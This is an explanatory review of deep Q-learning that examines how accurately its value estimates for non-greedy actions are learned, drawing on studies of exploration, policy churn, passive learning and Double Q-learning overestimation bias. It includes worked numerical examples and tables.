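# How accurately deep Q-learning values the actions it does not choose, and why this matters for robust control

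## Action values and what it means for one to be accurate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one of its basic methods. The agent keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow each available action in each situation. A deep Q-network produces these estimates with a neural network, and such agents have learned to play Atari video games from the screen image alone. With or without a neural network, the agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate and does not use the other estimates.

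The value estimates for actions the agent does not choose matter when something disturbs it. A slightly altered camera image, or a motor that fails to carry out a command, can make the agent take an action it had ranked second or last. In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions* (2021), Korkmaz asked how accurate the estimates for such actions are, and whether training an agent to withstand disturbances changes them. The answer depends on what "accurate" means, and the literature uses the word in more than one way.

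### States, rewards and the Q-learning update

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set the problem in a finite world that moves in steps. At each step the agent observes the state *s* and picks an action *a* from a fixed list. It then receives a reward *r*, and the world passes to a new state *s′*. The reward and the new state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on *s* and *a*. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Later rewards count for less, with a reward *k* steps away multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 after 100 steps counts for about 0.37.

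The action value Q(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following a given policy. When that policy is optimal, the usual symbol is Q\*. Several policies may be optimal, but Watkins and Dayan point out that the Q\* values are unique. Every action in every state therefore has one correct value under Q\*, including actions that no sensible policy would take.

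Q-learning looks for these answers without knowing the rules of the world. It starts from arbitrary estimates, and after each step it corrects one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\right]$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The bracket contains the target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the action with the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, γ = 0.9, and the highest estimate in the next state is 10. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and with α = 0.1 the estimate moves from 4 to 4.6. Because the target itself contains an estimate, this is called bootstrapping. Each update changes only the entry for the action the agent took in that state.

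Watkins and Dayan proved that these estimates converge to Q\* with probability 1. The proof assumes bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair, and infinitely many trials of every action in every state. Under those conditions, the estimates converge for all actions, including the bad ones.

The action with the highest estimated value in a state is the greedy action, and any other action available there is a non-greedy action. A learner that always took the greedy action would never find out about the rest, so during training it takes a random action with some probability κ, the exploration rate. (Most papers write ε for this rate. Here ε stands for the size of a disturbance.)

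### The deep Q-network

No table can hold an entry for every possible Atari screen, so *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network. The network takes the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs an estimated value for every available action in a single pass. The number of actions ranges from 4 to 18, depending on the game.

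Training works on stored experience. The agent saves each transition (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, which in the 2013 experiments held the most recent million frames, and the algorithm repeatedly draws a small random batch from it. For each transition in the batch it adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared error

$$\left(r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b;\theta^{-}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2$$

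The weights θ⁻ belong to the target network, a time-delayed copy of the main network (Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*). The algorithm updates this copy only occasionally so that the targets stay fixed between updates. Mnih and colleagues lowered the exploration rate from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and kept it there for the remaining nine million.

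The convergence proof for tabular Q-learning does not carry over to deep Q-networks. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge when its estimates are not stored in a table, and Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that their method had no theoretical guarantee, though they saw no divergence in practice. The accuracy of a deep Q-network's values, for greedy and non-greedy actions alike, therefore has to be tested empirically.

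### Two readings of a non-greedy value

Suppose a trained network outputs 9 for some non-greedy action. This number estimates the value of taking that action once, now, but doesn't specify what the agent does afterwards. There are two possibilities.

Under the first reading, the agent acts optimally after taking the action, and the number is an estimate of Q\*. Under the second, the agent follows its current greedy policy, however flawed. The two values can differ greatly. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward but leads to a room where perfect play would collect 10, while this agent, which plays the room badly, collects 4. With γ = 0.9, the action is worth 9 under the first reading and 3.6 under the second. The choice of reading can even change the order of two non-greedy actions. If another action gives a reward of 5 immediately and ends the game, it is worse than entering the room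 for a perfect player but better for this agent.

Authors do not always distinguish the readings. Watkins and Dayan aim to learn Q\*. Mnih and colleagues also define their values as Q\*, but when they track training progress, they treat the network's output as an estimate of the reward the agent can obtain by following its own policy. Korkmaz (2026) adopts the second reading outright in *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, where the value of the *i*-th ranked action should be the return from taking that action once and the top-ranked action in every later state.

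If the greedy policy is optimal, the two true values are the same. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, note that learned values equal the true values of their own greedy policy only if they equal Q\*. A network that is wrong under either definition is therefore wrong somewhere under both.

The second reading is probably more useful for predicting how an agent will fare after a disturbance, because the imperfect agent itself has to recover. It is also easier to check. An experimenter can restore a saved state, force the action once, let the agent continue greedily, and average the discounted reward over many repeats. Since no policy can collect more than an optimal one, an estimate below this average is too low on either reading. An estimate above it is too high as a forecast for this agent, but may still be right about Q\*.

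Checking an estimate against Q\* requires computing Q\*, which is feasible only in small problems with known rules. Farahmand did this in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) for a random walk along a chain of 500 states, and found that the loss from acting on the estimates shrank much faster than their errors did.

Two other checks are common but cover less. Nagarajan and colleagues measure overestimation, the amount by which an estimated value exceeds the true expected return, by comparing predicted with achieved returns while the agent plays. This tests the second reading, but only for the actions the agent takes. Other experiments force non-greedy actions and record the game score. The score cannot confirm the estimated values because it is in different units. Mnih and colleagues, for instance, replaced every positive reward in training with 1 and every negative one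 with −1, and the learned values are discounted while the score is not. The score can still be used to test the order of the values, so Korkmaz asks whether the loss of score grows as the forced action moves down the network's ranking.

Such experiments often force the action in many states of one episode, and neither reading covers repeated deviations. Bellemare and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can either abstain from cake or eat it, which brings an immediate reward and a 50% chance of entering a bad state permanently. Abstaining is optimal and worth 0. If eating once and then always abstaining is worth −0.1, a policy of eating whenever possible is worth about −0.18 at γ = 0.9, which is not one of the Q\* values. *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (2026) gives a starker case, with a single state that never changes and two actions whose rewards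 are 1 and 0. At γ = 0.99 their Q\* values are 100 and 99, so the second action looks almost as good as the first, but a policy that always takes it gets no reward.

### Value error, ordering error and the action gap

Consider a state with three actions, A, B and C, and two networks that have learned different values for them.

| Action | True value | Network X | Network Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
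| B | 9.8 | 9.7 | 2.5 |
| C | 2 | 2.1 | 9.6 |

Assume both networks pick the best action in every state, so the two readings agree on the true values. The value error, which is the difference between an estimate and the true value, never exceeds 0.1 for X. Y's estimate is exact for A, but 7.3 too low for B and 7.6 too high for C. Y also makes an ordering error, ranking two actions in the opposite order to their true values.

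The agents behave identically while A is available. If A is unavailable for a single step, the agent with network X chooses B and loses 0.2, while the agent with network Y chooses C and loses 8.

The action the network ranks second is a2, and the one it ranks lowest is aw. In X, a2 is B. In Y, a2 is C, and aw is nearly as good as the best action.

Value errors and ordering errors need not occur together. A network that had learned 15, 14.8 and 7 would overestimate every action by 5 but still rank them correctly, so its agent would fall back on B just as X's does. A network that had learned 9.85, 9.95 and 2 would have no value error above 0.15, yet it would rank B above A. That mistake lowers the expected return by 0.2, while confusing B with C lowers it by 7.8 whenever the agent has to choose between them. A count of ordering errors is therefore of little use without the differences between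 the swapped actions' true values.

The action gap is the value of the best action minus the value of the second best. Farahmand defined it on the true values, but many later papers, including those by Nagarajan and colleagues and by Korkmaz, apply the term to learned values. In the example, the true gap is 0.2, while the learned gap is 0.3 for X and 0.4 for Y. Anyone who took a wide learned gap as a sign of good values would wrongly prefer Y. The learned gap can be tiny in trained agents. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a 2016 measurement on the Atari game Seaquest, where an agent's action values averaged 15 and its learned gap averaged 0.04.

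*Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) rightly criticizes the gap, even when the true values are known, because it measures the value lost by skipping the best action once, not the difference between two policies. In the one-state example above, the true gap is 1, but the policy that always takes the worse action falls short by 100. The losses of 0.2 and 8 also assume that A is available again at the next step. If the fault were permanent, either agent could lose much more.

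### Disturbances and the ordinary test score

An observation perturbation changes what an agent sees, while an action perturbation changes the action it executes. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), an attacker replaces the true observation with another within a distance ε, the perturbation radius. The agent chooses its action from the altered observation, but the environment moves on from the true state. The altered input shifts the network's outputs, and if they shift enough relative to one another, a different action has the highest value. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) models an action perturbation as a bounded change added to the policy's chosen action, which suits continuous commands such as a motor's torque. For an agent that picks from a short list of actions,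 the counterpart is replacing one action with another, and faults and delays have a similar effect.

Agents are usually judged by the total reward they earn when they play undisturbed, but there is evidence that this can mislead. On the control task Plane3DCircle, *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) compared several learning methods that can draw on an existing controller. The method with the lowest undisturbed ceiling was the only one to keep a positive return when noise was added to the observations and a constant offset to the controller's actions at deployment. These methods were not deep Q-networks, and the result does not address how any of them ranked its actions, but it shows that undisturbed returns can put agents in the wrong order for disturbed conditions.

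X and Y get the same score because the score depends on the network only through the greedy action, which is the same for both in every state. Adding randomness to the test does not distinguish them. Mnih and colleagues evaluated their agents with 5% random actions, and Nagarajan and colleagues used "sticky" actions, where the game repeats the previous action with probability 0.25. But a random action is equally likely to be B or C with either network, and a sticky action only repeats the previous one. Comparing predicted with achieved returns does not distinguish them either, since both networks correctly predict 10 for the action they take. To tell X from Y, an experimenter has to make the lower-ranked values affect the agent's behavior, for instance by removing A or by forcing each agent to take its second choice.

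## Non-greedy actions are rarely tried, and their errors are corrected unevenly

An agent with network Y could play for a long time without correcting its mistaken ranking of B and C, because it would keep choosing A. Random actions during training can reveal such errors, but deep Q-learning uses few random actions. Most of the correction comes from greedy actions, which reveal some errors much more readily than others.

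### Counting the visits

In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied two widely used Atari agents, Double DQN and R2D2. Double DQN is a deep Q-network with a modified target that reduces overestimation, and R2D2 is a larger, related agent with a memory. Both had an exploration rate κ of about 0.01 for all or nearly all of training.

In a game with 18 actions, an agent that chooses uniformly at random 1% of the time, and greedily otherwise, takes a given non-greedy action with probability 0.01/18, or about once in 1,800 visits to a state. The probability that it takes any non-greedy action is 0.01 × 17/18, or 0.94%. Double DQN's replay buffer holds a million transitions, so about 9,400 of them would record a non-greedy action. Each non-greedy rank, from second to last, would have about 560 examples across the whole game. Double DQN trains on batches of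 32 transitions, and roughly three in four batches would contain no non-greedy action.

In a game whose screens seldom repeat exactly, the buffer holds only one action for most states. The network's values for the other 17 actions depend on what it has learned from similar states. More exploration or fewer actions would reduce the shortage of data on these actions. At the exploration rate of 0.1 that Mnih and colleagues used, a given non-greedy action out of 18 is tried on average once in 180 visits to a state. All these figures assume that the greedy action in a state never changes. It changes often during training, so the real counts are higher, at least for actions that the network ranks near the top.

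### Greedy play tests overestimates and misses underestimates

Suppose every game reaches the same state, where any action the agent chooses ends the game. Action A gives a reward of 10, B gives 8, C gives 9.8, and the other 15 actions give 0. The agent's estimates are correct for A and the 15 zero-reward actions, but its estimate for B is too high at 12 and its estimate for C is too low at 5. The learning rate is 0.1 and κ is 0.01.

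B has the highest estimate, so the agent picks it and receives 8. B's estimate falls from 12 to 11.6, and to 9.9 after seven such visits. A is now the greedy action, and the agent returns to B only by chance. It has probably not tried C.

| Action | True value | Starting estimate | After 7 visits | After 12,600 more visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
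| C | 9.8 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

The rapid correction of B stops as soon as its estimate drops below A's, when it is still 1.9 too high. After that, the agent tries B only when it acts at random, so the remaining error shrinks slowly. Over the next 12,600 visits, the agent can expect to try B and C about seven times each, and it still ranks B above C. It ranks them correctly only after about 23,000 visits.

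As with network Y, the ordering error does not affect the score. If A became unavailable, the agent would lose 2 instead of 0.2. Underestimating the second-best action lowers reward only when something disturbs the agent, whereas underestimating the best action lowers it at every visit.

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) state the general rule that exploitation corrects overestimates and exploration corrects underestimates. This asymmetry should carry over from the example to a deep network, because it comes from how the agent gathers its data. The timings do not, because in a deep network an update for A can also shift the values of B and C.

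Overestimates can also go uncorrected. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a case in a small maze called Four Rooms, using PPO, which adjusts a policy directly with the help of estimated state values. The value network overestimated the value of regions that the agent seldom visited, and the policy got worse there. Further updates steered the agent away from those regions, so it never gathered the data that would have corrected the estimates. This is only indirect evidence about Q-learning, because PPO does not choose actions just by taking the one with the highest value, but it shows that an overestimate is corrected only if it leads the agent to visit the overestimated region.

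### Trying an action is not always enough

In the example, each try revealed the action's true value because the game ended immediately. With bootstrapping, the target itself may be wrong. In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) define "corrective feedback" as the loop in which an agent chooses an action it overestimates, observes the true result and lowers the estimate. They argue that Q-learning often lacks this loop, even when the agent keeps collecting new data.

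Their example is a tree with seven states. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right until it reaches one of four leaves, where it receives a reward and the episode ends. Every episode passes through the root, but only some reach any given leaf. The leaf values therefore stay wrong longest, and each update higher up copies their errors. The function approximator also treats some states as alike, so a bad update to one state can spoil a correct value for another. More visits to the root do not help, because its error comes from the states below it. Training on the leaves first and then working upwards avoids most of the bad targets.

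Kumar and colleagues also tested this on small problems where they could compute Q\*. They gave the algorithm every transition, which ruled out a shortage of data as the explanation. When the network learned from true values, errors shrank in the states the policy visited most, until learning converged at around iteration 25. With bootstrapped targets, errors tended to grow in the more visited states for long periods. Training only on the latest policy's data could settle on values far from Q\*, although the network could represent better ones. A replay buffer made this less common, but the error still rose sharply at times, even after the policy was nearly optimal.

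They also proved a lower bound. For a family of problems with 2^H states and two actions, Q-learning trained on the data it collects either fails to converge or needs a number of update rounds that grows at least in proportion to γ^(−H). This bound is small at ordinary discount factors. With H = 20, or about a million states, γ^(−H) is only 1.2 at γ = 0.99 and 8.2 at γ = 0.9. The theorem shows that the problem can occur, but the experiments are better evidence of its size.

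The remedy, DisCor, gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. A second network learns an estimate Δ of the accumulated error in each action value, and each transition receives the weight

$$w(s,a) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\gamma\,\Delta(s',b)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *b* is the greedy action in the next state, and τ sets how sharply the weight falls as the estimated error grows. On a benchmark of ten robot tasks learned together, adding DisCor to a standard method for continuous actions raised the success rate by half. After 500,000 steps, the method was making progress on seven of the ten tasks with DisCor and on three without it. On the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Asterix, DisCor usually learned faster and scored higher than an ordinary deep Q-network.

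None of these results measures non-greedy actions separately. Kumar and colleagues average the value error over the states and actions that the current policy produces, so an action the policy takes once in 1,800 visits hardly affects the average. DisCor only reweights stored transitions. It can keep a bad target from spreading, but it cannot supply experience of an action missing from the buffer.

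### Learning from another agent's experience

Ostrovski and colleagues isolated the effect of missing experience by training two Double DQN agents in tandem. The active agent plays the game and fills the replay buffer. The passive agent starts from different random weights and trains on the same batches in the same order, but its choices never enter the data. If the data were enough to determine the values, the two agents should play about equally well after training.

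The passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent across 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps, the two networks' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. Ostrovski and colleagues informally observed that the networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent preferred, but that their values for the other actions differed more. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew as training went on.

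The 75% is not an error rate, because the networks may rank almost equally good actions differently and the comparison does not involve true values. But the low scores show that many of the differences hurt performance.

Ostrovski and colleagues ran several variations of the experiment to narrow down the cause. When the passive network used the active network's targets, it no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but its score hardly improved except in the easiest games. They concluded that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but does not cause it. This is compatible with Kumar and colleagues' finding, because Kumar's group supplied every transition and so studied bad targets without missing data.

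The passive agent's relative performance improved when the active agent took random actions more often. Sticky actions made no substantial difference, presumably because they add little evidence about neglected actions. A larger replay buffer mostly delayed the decline, and extra updates on the same data made the decline worse.

In another variation, the passive network learned to copy the active network's outputs for all actions, instead of learning only from the action taken. The gap in scores shrank greatly and vanished in some games, although the passive agent still fell short in others. This suggests that the passive agent mainly lacked information about the actions missing from the data.

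In the "forked" experiments, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent, whose frozen policy then supplied all further data. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It collapsed even when Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the bootstrapped targets with the actual returns from play. The network's prediction error on the data fell, but its errors on rare actions grew until some of those actions became greedy.

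The active agent has as little data about its rare actions as the passive agent does. Its advantage is that when it overestimates an action, it tends to try that action and can correct the estimate from the result. The passive agent never learns from acting on its own overestimates. The tandem results are therefore mostly evidence about overestimates. If both networks undervalued an action that neither needed, their scores would not change.

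In Ostrovski and colleagues' test on four games, making 10–20% of a passive agent's training data its own helped substantially, and an even mix removed the gap between it and the active agent. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, ran a similar test on 55 Atari games with a shared buffer. The passive agent generated 10% of the data and still did significantly worse than its active partner. They found a similar loss in groups of ten agents that pool their data, where each member produces a tenth of it. The members did better than the passive agent in the tandem, which Lin and colleagues think was probably because the pooled data covered a wider range of states and actions. Broader data therefore seems to help, but since the members still lost performance, it does not fully replace data from an agent's own mistakes.

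Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, extended the comparison to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. Over 31 tasks, mostly in robotics, the passive agents again did worse. In a maze, the training data had covered the cells on the active agent's final route a median of 650 times, compared with 37 for the tandem agent's route. Adding 10% of self-generated data brought performance back to the active agent's level. A schedule that collected new data only when the model's errors were high did the same with less than 6% on average. A trained agent of this kind lacks experience of states as much as of actions, since one unfamiliar action leads to states where every estimate is poor.

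In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) examined the values more directly, using an agent that controls a simulated walking dog through continuous movements. They restored saved states in the simulator, took the action the current policy preferred and compared the network's value for it with the one-step target. The error was larger than on held-out data from the agent's earlier behavior. The policy had changed since that data was collected, so the agent was about to use actions whose values the network predicted poorly. The experiment did not test the lowest-valued actions, which the agent had even less reason to try.

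The same issue arises outside simulators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to send or drop a notification. Its first deep Q-network learns entirely from the logs of the system it replaces, and a network trained this way can assign unrealistic values to choices it never observed. The values of sending and dropping both matter because the probability of sending depends on the difference between them. In live comparisons, the new system initially performed about as well as the old one, then improved as it was retrained daily with data from its own decisions. This improvement is consistent with the tandem results, though other effects of retraining could also have contributed.

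### The greedy action keeps changing

Frequent changes in which action is greedy counteract the shortage of data on non-greedy actions. Schaul and colleagues, who call this policy churn, found that the greedy action changes far more often than assumed in the visit count. Across 15 Atari games, a single update changed it in an average of about 9% of states for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, the median guess was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

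Double DQN makes one update for every four actions, so it makes 250,000 updates while a million new transitions enter the buffer. At a 9% rate of change per update, the greedy action in an average state would change more than 20,000 times over that period. Many actions that are non-greedy now must therefore have been greedy a little earlier, so the buffer contains far more variety than 9,400 random actions would provide.

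This variety can be enough for learning. Schaul and colleagues set κ to zero after the first 2% of training, and Double DQN still performed well in many games. In a second test, they reduced churn by having the agent act with the target network, which changed only once every 7,500 updates. This sometimes lowered performance even when the agent still took random actions. When they also removed random actions, performance collapsed in most games.

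However, churn makes some non-greedy actions greedy more often than others. An action becomes greedy only when its estimate rises above all the others, which takes a much smaller change for an action just below the top. Schaul and colleagues therefore expect churn to favor actions whose estimated values are already nearly optimal. In a small game called Catch, where they could compute the true values, churn late in training was concentrated in states where the choice of action made no difference. The evidence from Atari is less clear, because the switches did not follow the known groups of equivalent actions. Churn still probably supplies much more data about a2 than about aw. It supplies the least about an action whose estimate is far too low, like C in the example.

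More churn also does not always improve learning. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argue that unintended changes in the values and in the policy feed into later updates and compound. When they penalized changes in the network's values on a separate batch of data, churn fell, and Double DQN learned faster and reached higher final scores on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games.

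The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Schaul and colleagues also had the agent act with a copy of the network that they refreshed at various intervals. Refreshing it about every 1,000 updates kept most of the exploration benefit. An agent seems to need some turnover in its greedy actions, but far less than deep Q-learning produces. The excess adds instability and rarely switches the agent to the actions with the least data. Late in training, after scores had stopped improving, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update, so much of this churn was not correcting errors that affected the score.

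### Learning only from near-optimal actions

Non-greedy actions are scarcest when all the data come from an expert. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a simple test in *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A car on a line between −5 and 5 chooses an action between −1 and 1, which moves it by twice that amount. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching position 0 and a penalty of 30 times the square of the action. The penalty is 30 for a full-strength action and 0.3 for an action of 0.1. Kim and colleagues divided positions and actions into 500 steps each and exactly computed Q\*, the true value of each action at each position.

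They then made two training sets. The "medium" set contained actions within 0.5 of the optimal one, and the "expert" set contained actions within 0.05. They trained a small neural network to reproduce the true values at the sampled points, so the test involved no bootstrapping and no wrong labels.

The network trained on medium data estimated Q\* well, but the one trained on expert data gave bad actions nearly the same value as the best action in each state. The expert data contained only actions with almost identical values, so the network could not learn from it that other actions have lower values. Training with bootstrapped targets gave a similar result.

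An estimate that is flat across actions overestimates nearly every non-greedy action, and small errors then determine which action has the highest estimated value. This had severe consequences when Kim and colleagues trained policies to pick the highest-valued action on three simulated walking and running tasks.

| Task | Score after expert data | Score after mixed-quality data |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −4.1 | 52.8 |
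| Hopper | 1.8 | 92.1 |
| Walker2d | −0.2 | 91.2 |

The expert data were still useful for learning what to do. A method that imitates the recorded actions, without relying on action values, scored between 91 and 110 on the same three sets. But the data gave the agent's value network almost no information about the alternative actions.

A deep Q-network late in training is in a similar but less extreme position, because its data come mostly from its own good actions. However, the agent still acts on its estimates, so if an overestimated action becomes the highest-valued one, the agent will try it and can discover the error. The network also has a separate output for each action, whereas Kim and colleagues' networks take the action as an input and extend values from one action to its neighbors. A deep Q-network's errors therefore need not appear as a flat line. Their form depends on the training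 targets and on the parts of the network that all the outputs share.

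## How training targets and shared networks blur the differences between actions

Some errors in the values of non-greedy actions would remain even with more data on those actions. The training target introduces errors, and a network that computes all the values from shared layers has difficulty distinguishing similar values.

### Only the highest value in the next state enters the target

A deep Q-network trains its estimate for an action towards r + γ max Q(s′,b), which uses only the largest estimate in the next state. Network Y from the earlier example learned values of 10, 2.5 and 9.6 for actions A, B and C, whose true values are 10, 9.8 and 2. Any action that leads to this state gets a target based on 10, which is correct. The errors for B and C therefore don't affect the targets for earlier states, and training on those states cannot reveal them.

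An error in a lower-ranked action's value spreads only if it makes that action rank first. If Y's estimate for C rose from 9.6 to 12, every target based on this state would become too high by 2γ, but if it fell to −5, no target would change. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) notes that greedy selection is more likely to pass on overestimates than underestimates. Underestimating a non-greedy action harms no other estimate, which is one more reason the error can last for most of training.

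Errors spread more easily from the values of greedy actions to those of non-greedy actions than the other way around. The target for a non-greedy action includes the highest estimate in the next state, so an error in that estimate also enters the non-greedy action's value.

### The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high

Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate averages 10, but the higher of the two averages 10.5, because it is 11 in three of the four possible cases and 9 only when both estimates are too low.

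The bias grows with the number of actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) considered *m* equally good actions whose errors are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. They proved that the highest estimate is too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. To see why, rescale each error to lie between 0 and 1. The probability that all *m* of them fall below some number *u* is u^m, which gives the largest an average of m/(m + 1). Converting back to the original scale gives

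$$2\cdot\frac{m}{m+1}-1=\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

This is 0.33 for two actions and 0.89 for 18. The errors need not be independent, or even random. If the estimates for m equally good actions are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the highest one is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

This bias differs between states, so it can put non-greedy actions in the wrong order. Suppose B and C give no immediate reward. B leads to a state with the two noisy estimates above, and C leads to a state with a single action worth 10.2. At γ = 0.99, C is worth 10.1 and B is worth 9.9. But the average target for B is 0.99 × 10.5, or 10.4, so a network trained on these targets would tend to rank B above C.

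### Using a second estimate to evaluate the chosen action

Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, keeps two sets of estimates and trains them on different experience. It uses one set to choose the action that looks best in the next state and the other to estimate that action's value. If the first set overrates an action by chance, the second does not tend to overrate it too. The table shows the average value that each method would use in its target, with errors of plus or minus 1 as before.

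| True values of the two actions | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 10 and 9 | 10.25 | 9.75 |
| 10 and 7 | 10 | 10 |

When the actions are worth 10 and 9, Double Q-learning picks the worse one in a quarter of cases, so its average estimate is too low. Neither method is biased when the gap between the true values is too wide for the errors to reverse their order.

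Double DQN, the 2016 adaptation by van Hasselt and colleagues, needs no additional network. The current network picks the action, and the target network evaluates it:

$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \arg\max_{b} Q(s',b;\theta);\theta^{-}\big)$$

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" measured overestimation by averaging the network's highest output over 125,000 steps of play and comparing it with the discounted reward that the trained agent actually collected. The ordinary deep Q-network overestimated in all 49 Atari games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the network's scores dropped when the overestimates began to grow. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the true returns, and it raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%. Overestimation was not always harmful, since the ordinary network played Pong optimally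 while slightly overestimating its returns.

Double DQN only partly separates the two estimates, because the target network is an older copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) therefore trains two value functions, each evaluating the actions the other picks. They share all hidden layers but have separate output layers and learn from different batches of stored experience.

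Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games. Deep Double Q-learning reduced the overestimation in 42 games and outperformed Double DQN in 47. Its aggregate score was 31% higher. It also made half as many updates, but this does not explain its lower overestimation. When Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the number of updates in a test on 11 games, it still overestimated less than Double DQN.

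They also varied how much the two functions share. With separate networks, overestimation fell so far that the values were often too low, and the improvement in aggregate score shrank to 23%. A version that shared only the early, image-processing layers had values in between and improved the score by 32%. Sharing layers evidently leads the two functions to make similar errors but also helps them learn, so the version with the most accurate values will not necessarily score highest.

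Both studies mostly measured the values of greedy actions. Van Hasselt and colleagues averaged only the highest output in each state, and Nagarajan and colleagues compared predictions with returns for the actions the agent took during evaluation. A less biased target should also improve the values of non-greedy actions, since their targets contain the same kind of maximum. But neither study checked this, or whether the lower-ranked actions were ranked more accurately.

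### Underestimation can also hide a large gap

The downward bias of Double Q-learning can make two very different actions look alike. Ren and colleagues show this in a two-state world. In the first state, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 or leave for a reward of 1. In the second, it receives 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100, so the true gap is 10.

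Ren and colleagues represented imperfect training by adding a random error of at most 1 to each estimate. These errors are small compared with the true gap, but the updates of Double Q-learning can still balance out on average when the estimated value of the first state is about 100.16. Staying then appears to be worth 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or 100.26, and leaving 100. Because the learned gap is only 0.26, the errors often reverse the order, and the method picks staying only 62% of the time. These frequent mistakes keep the estimated value of the first state low, which keeps the learned gap small.

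A learner may eventually leave such a point. Ren and colleagues compare it to a saddle point in optimization, which can slow progress without stopping it. They leave open whether ordinary Q-learning has similar false equilibria. Their example is a mathematical model of training rather than a measurement on a deep network, but it shows that the learning method can produce a small learned gap even when the true gap is large.

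With many actions, the bias of either method can become severe. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used an environment with a single state, where each action's reward has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so the true value of every action is 0. The table gives the highest value each method had learned after 10,000 steps at γ = 0.95, averaged over 1,000 runs.

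| Number of actions | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.6 | −27.4 |
| 40 | 32.8 | −40.2 |
| 60 | 36.7 | −48.9 |
| 80 | 39.6 | −53.5 |

Bootstrapping amplifies these errors because the state leads back to itself, so each update adds new bias to a target that already contains the old bias. At γ = 0.95, a constant bias in each update can add up to an error 20 times as large.

Li and colleagues propose a compromise that takes the K highest-ranked actions from the first set of estimates and uses the highest value that the second set gives any of them. Setting K to 1 gives Double Q-learning, and including every action restores the upward bias of Q-learning. With 80 actions, K = 6 brought the estimate to −0.6. The best K depended on the number of actions, and was 3 for 20 actions. This method gives some lower-ranked actions a role in the target, which ordinary Q-learning does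 not. The test cannot show whether this improves the ranking of those actions, because all the actions in the test are equally good.

### The value that all actions share dominates the loss

The actions available in one state often have similar values, because most of the future reward depends on the situation and not on the next move. It is therefore useful to split an action value into two parts:

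$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$$

Here V(s) is the value of the state under the agent's policy, and the advantage A(s,a) is how much better or worse the action is than V(s). The ranking of the actions depends only on their advantages.

The two parts can differ greatly in size. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) reports the Seaquest figures given earlier, an average value of about 15 and an average learned gap of about 0.04. With a gap that small, slight noise can reorder the top two actions.

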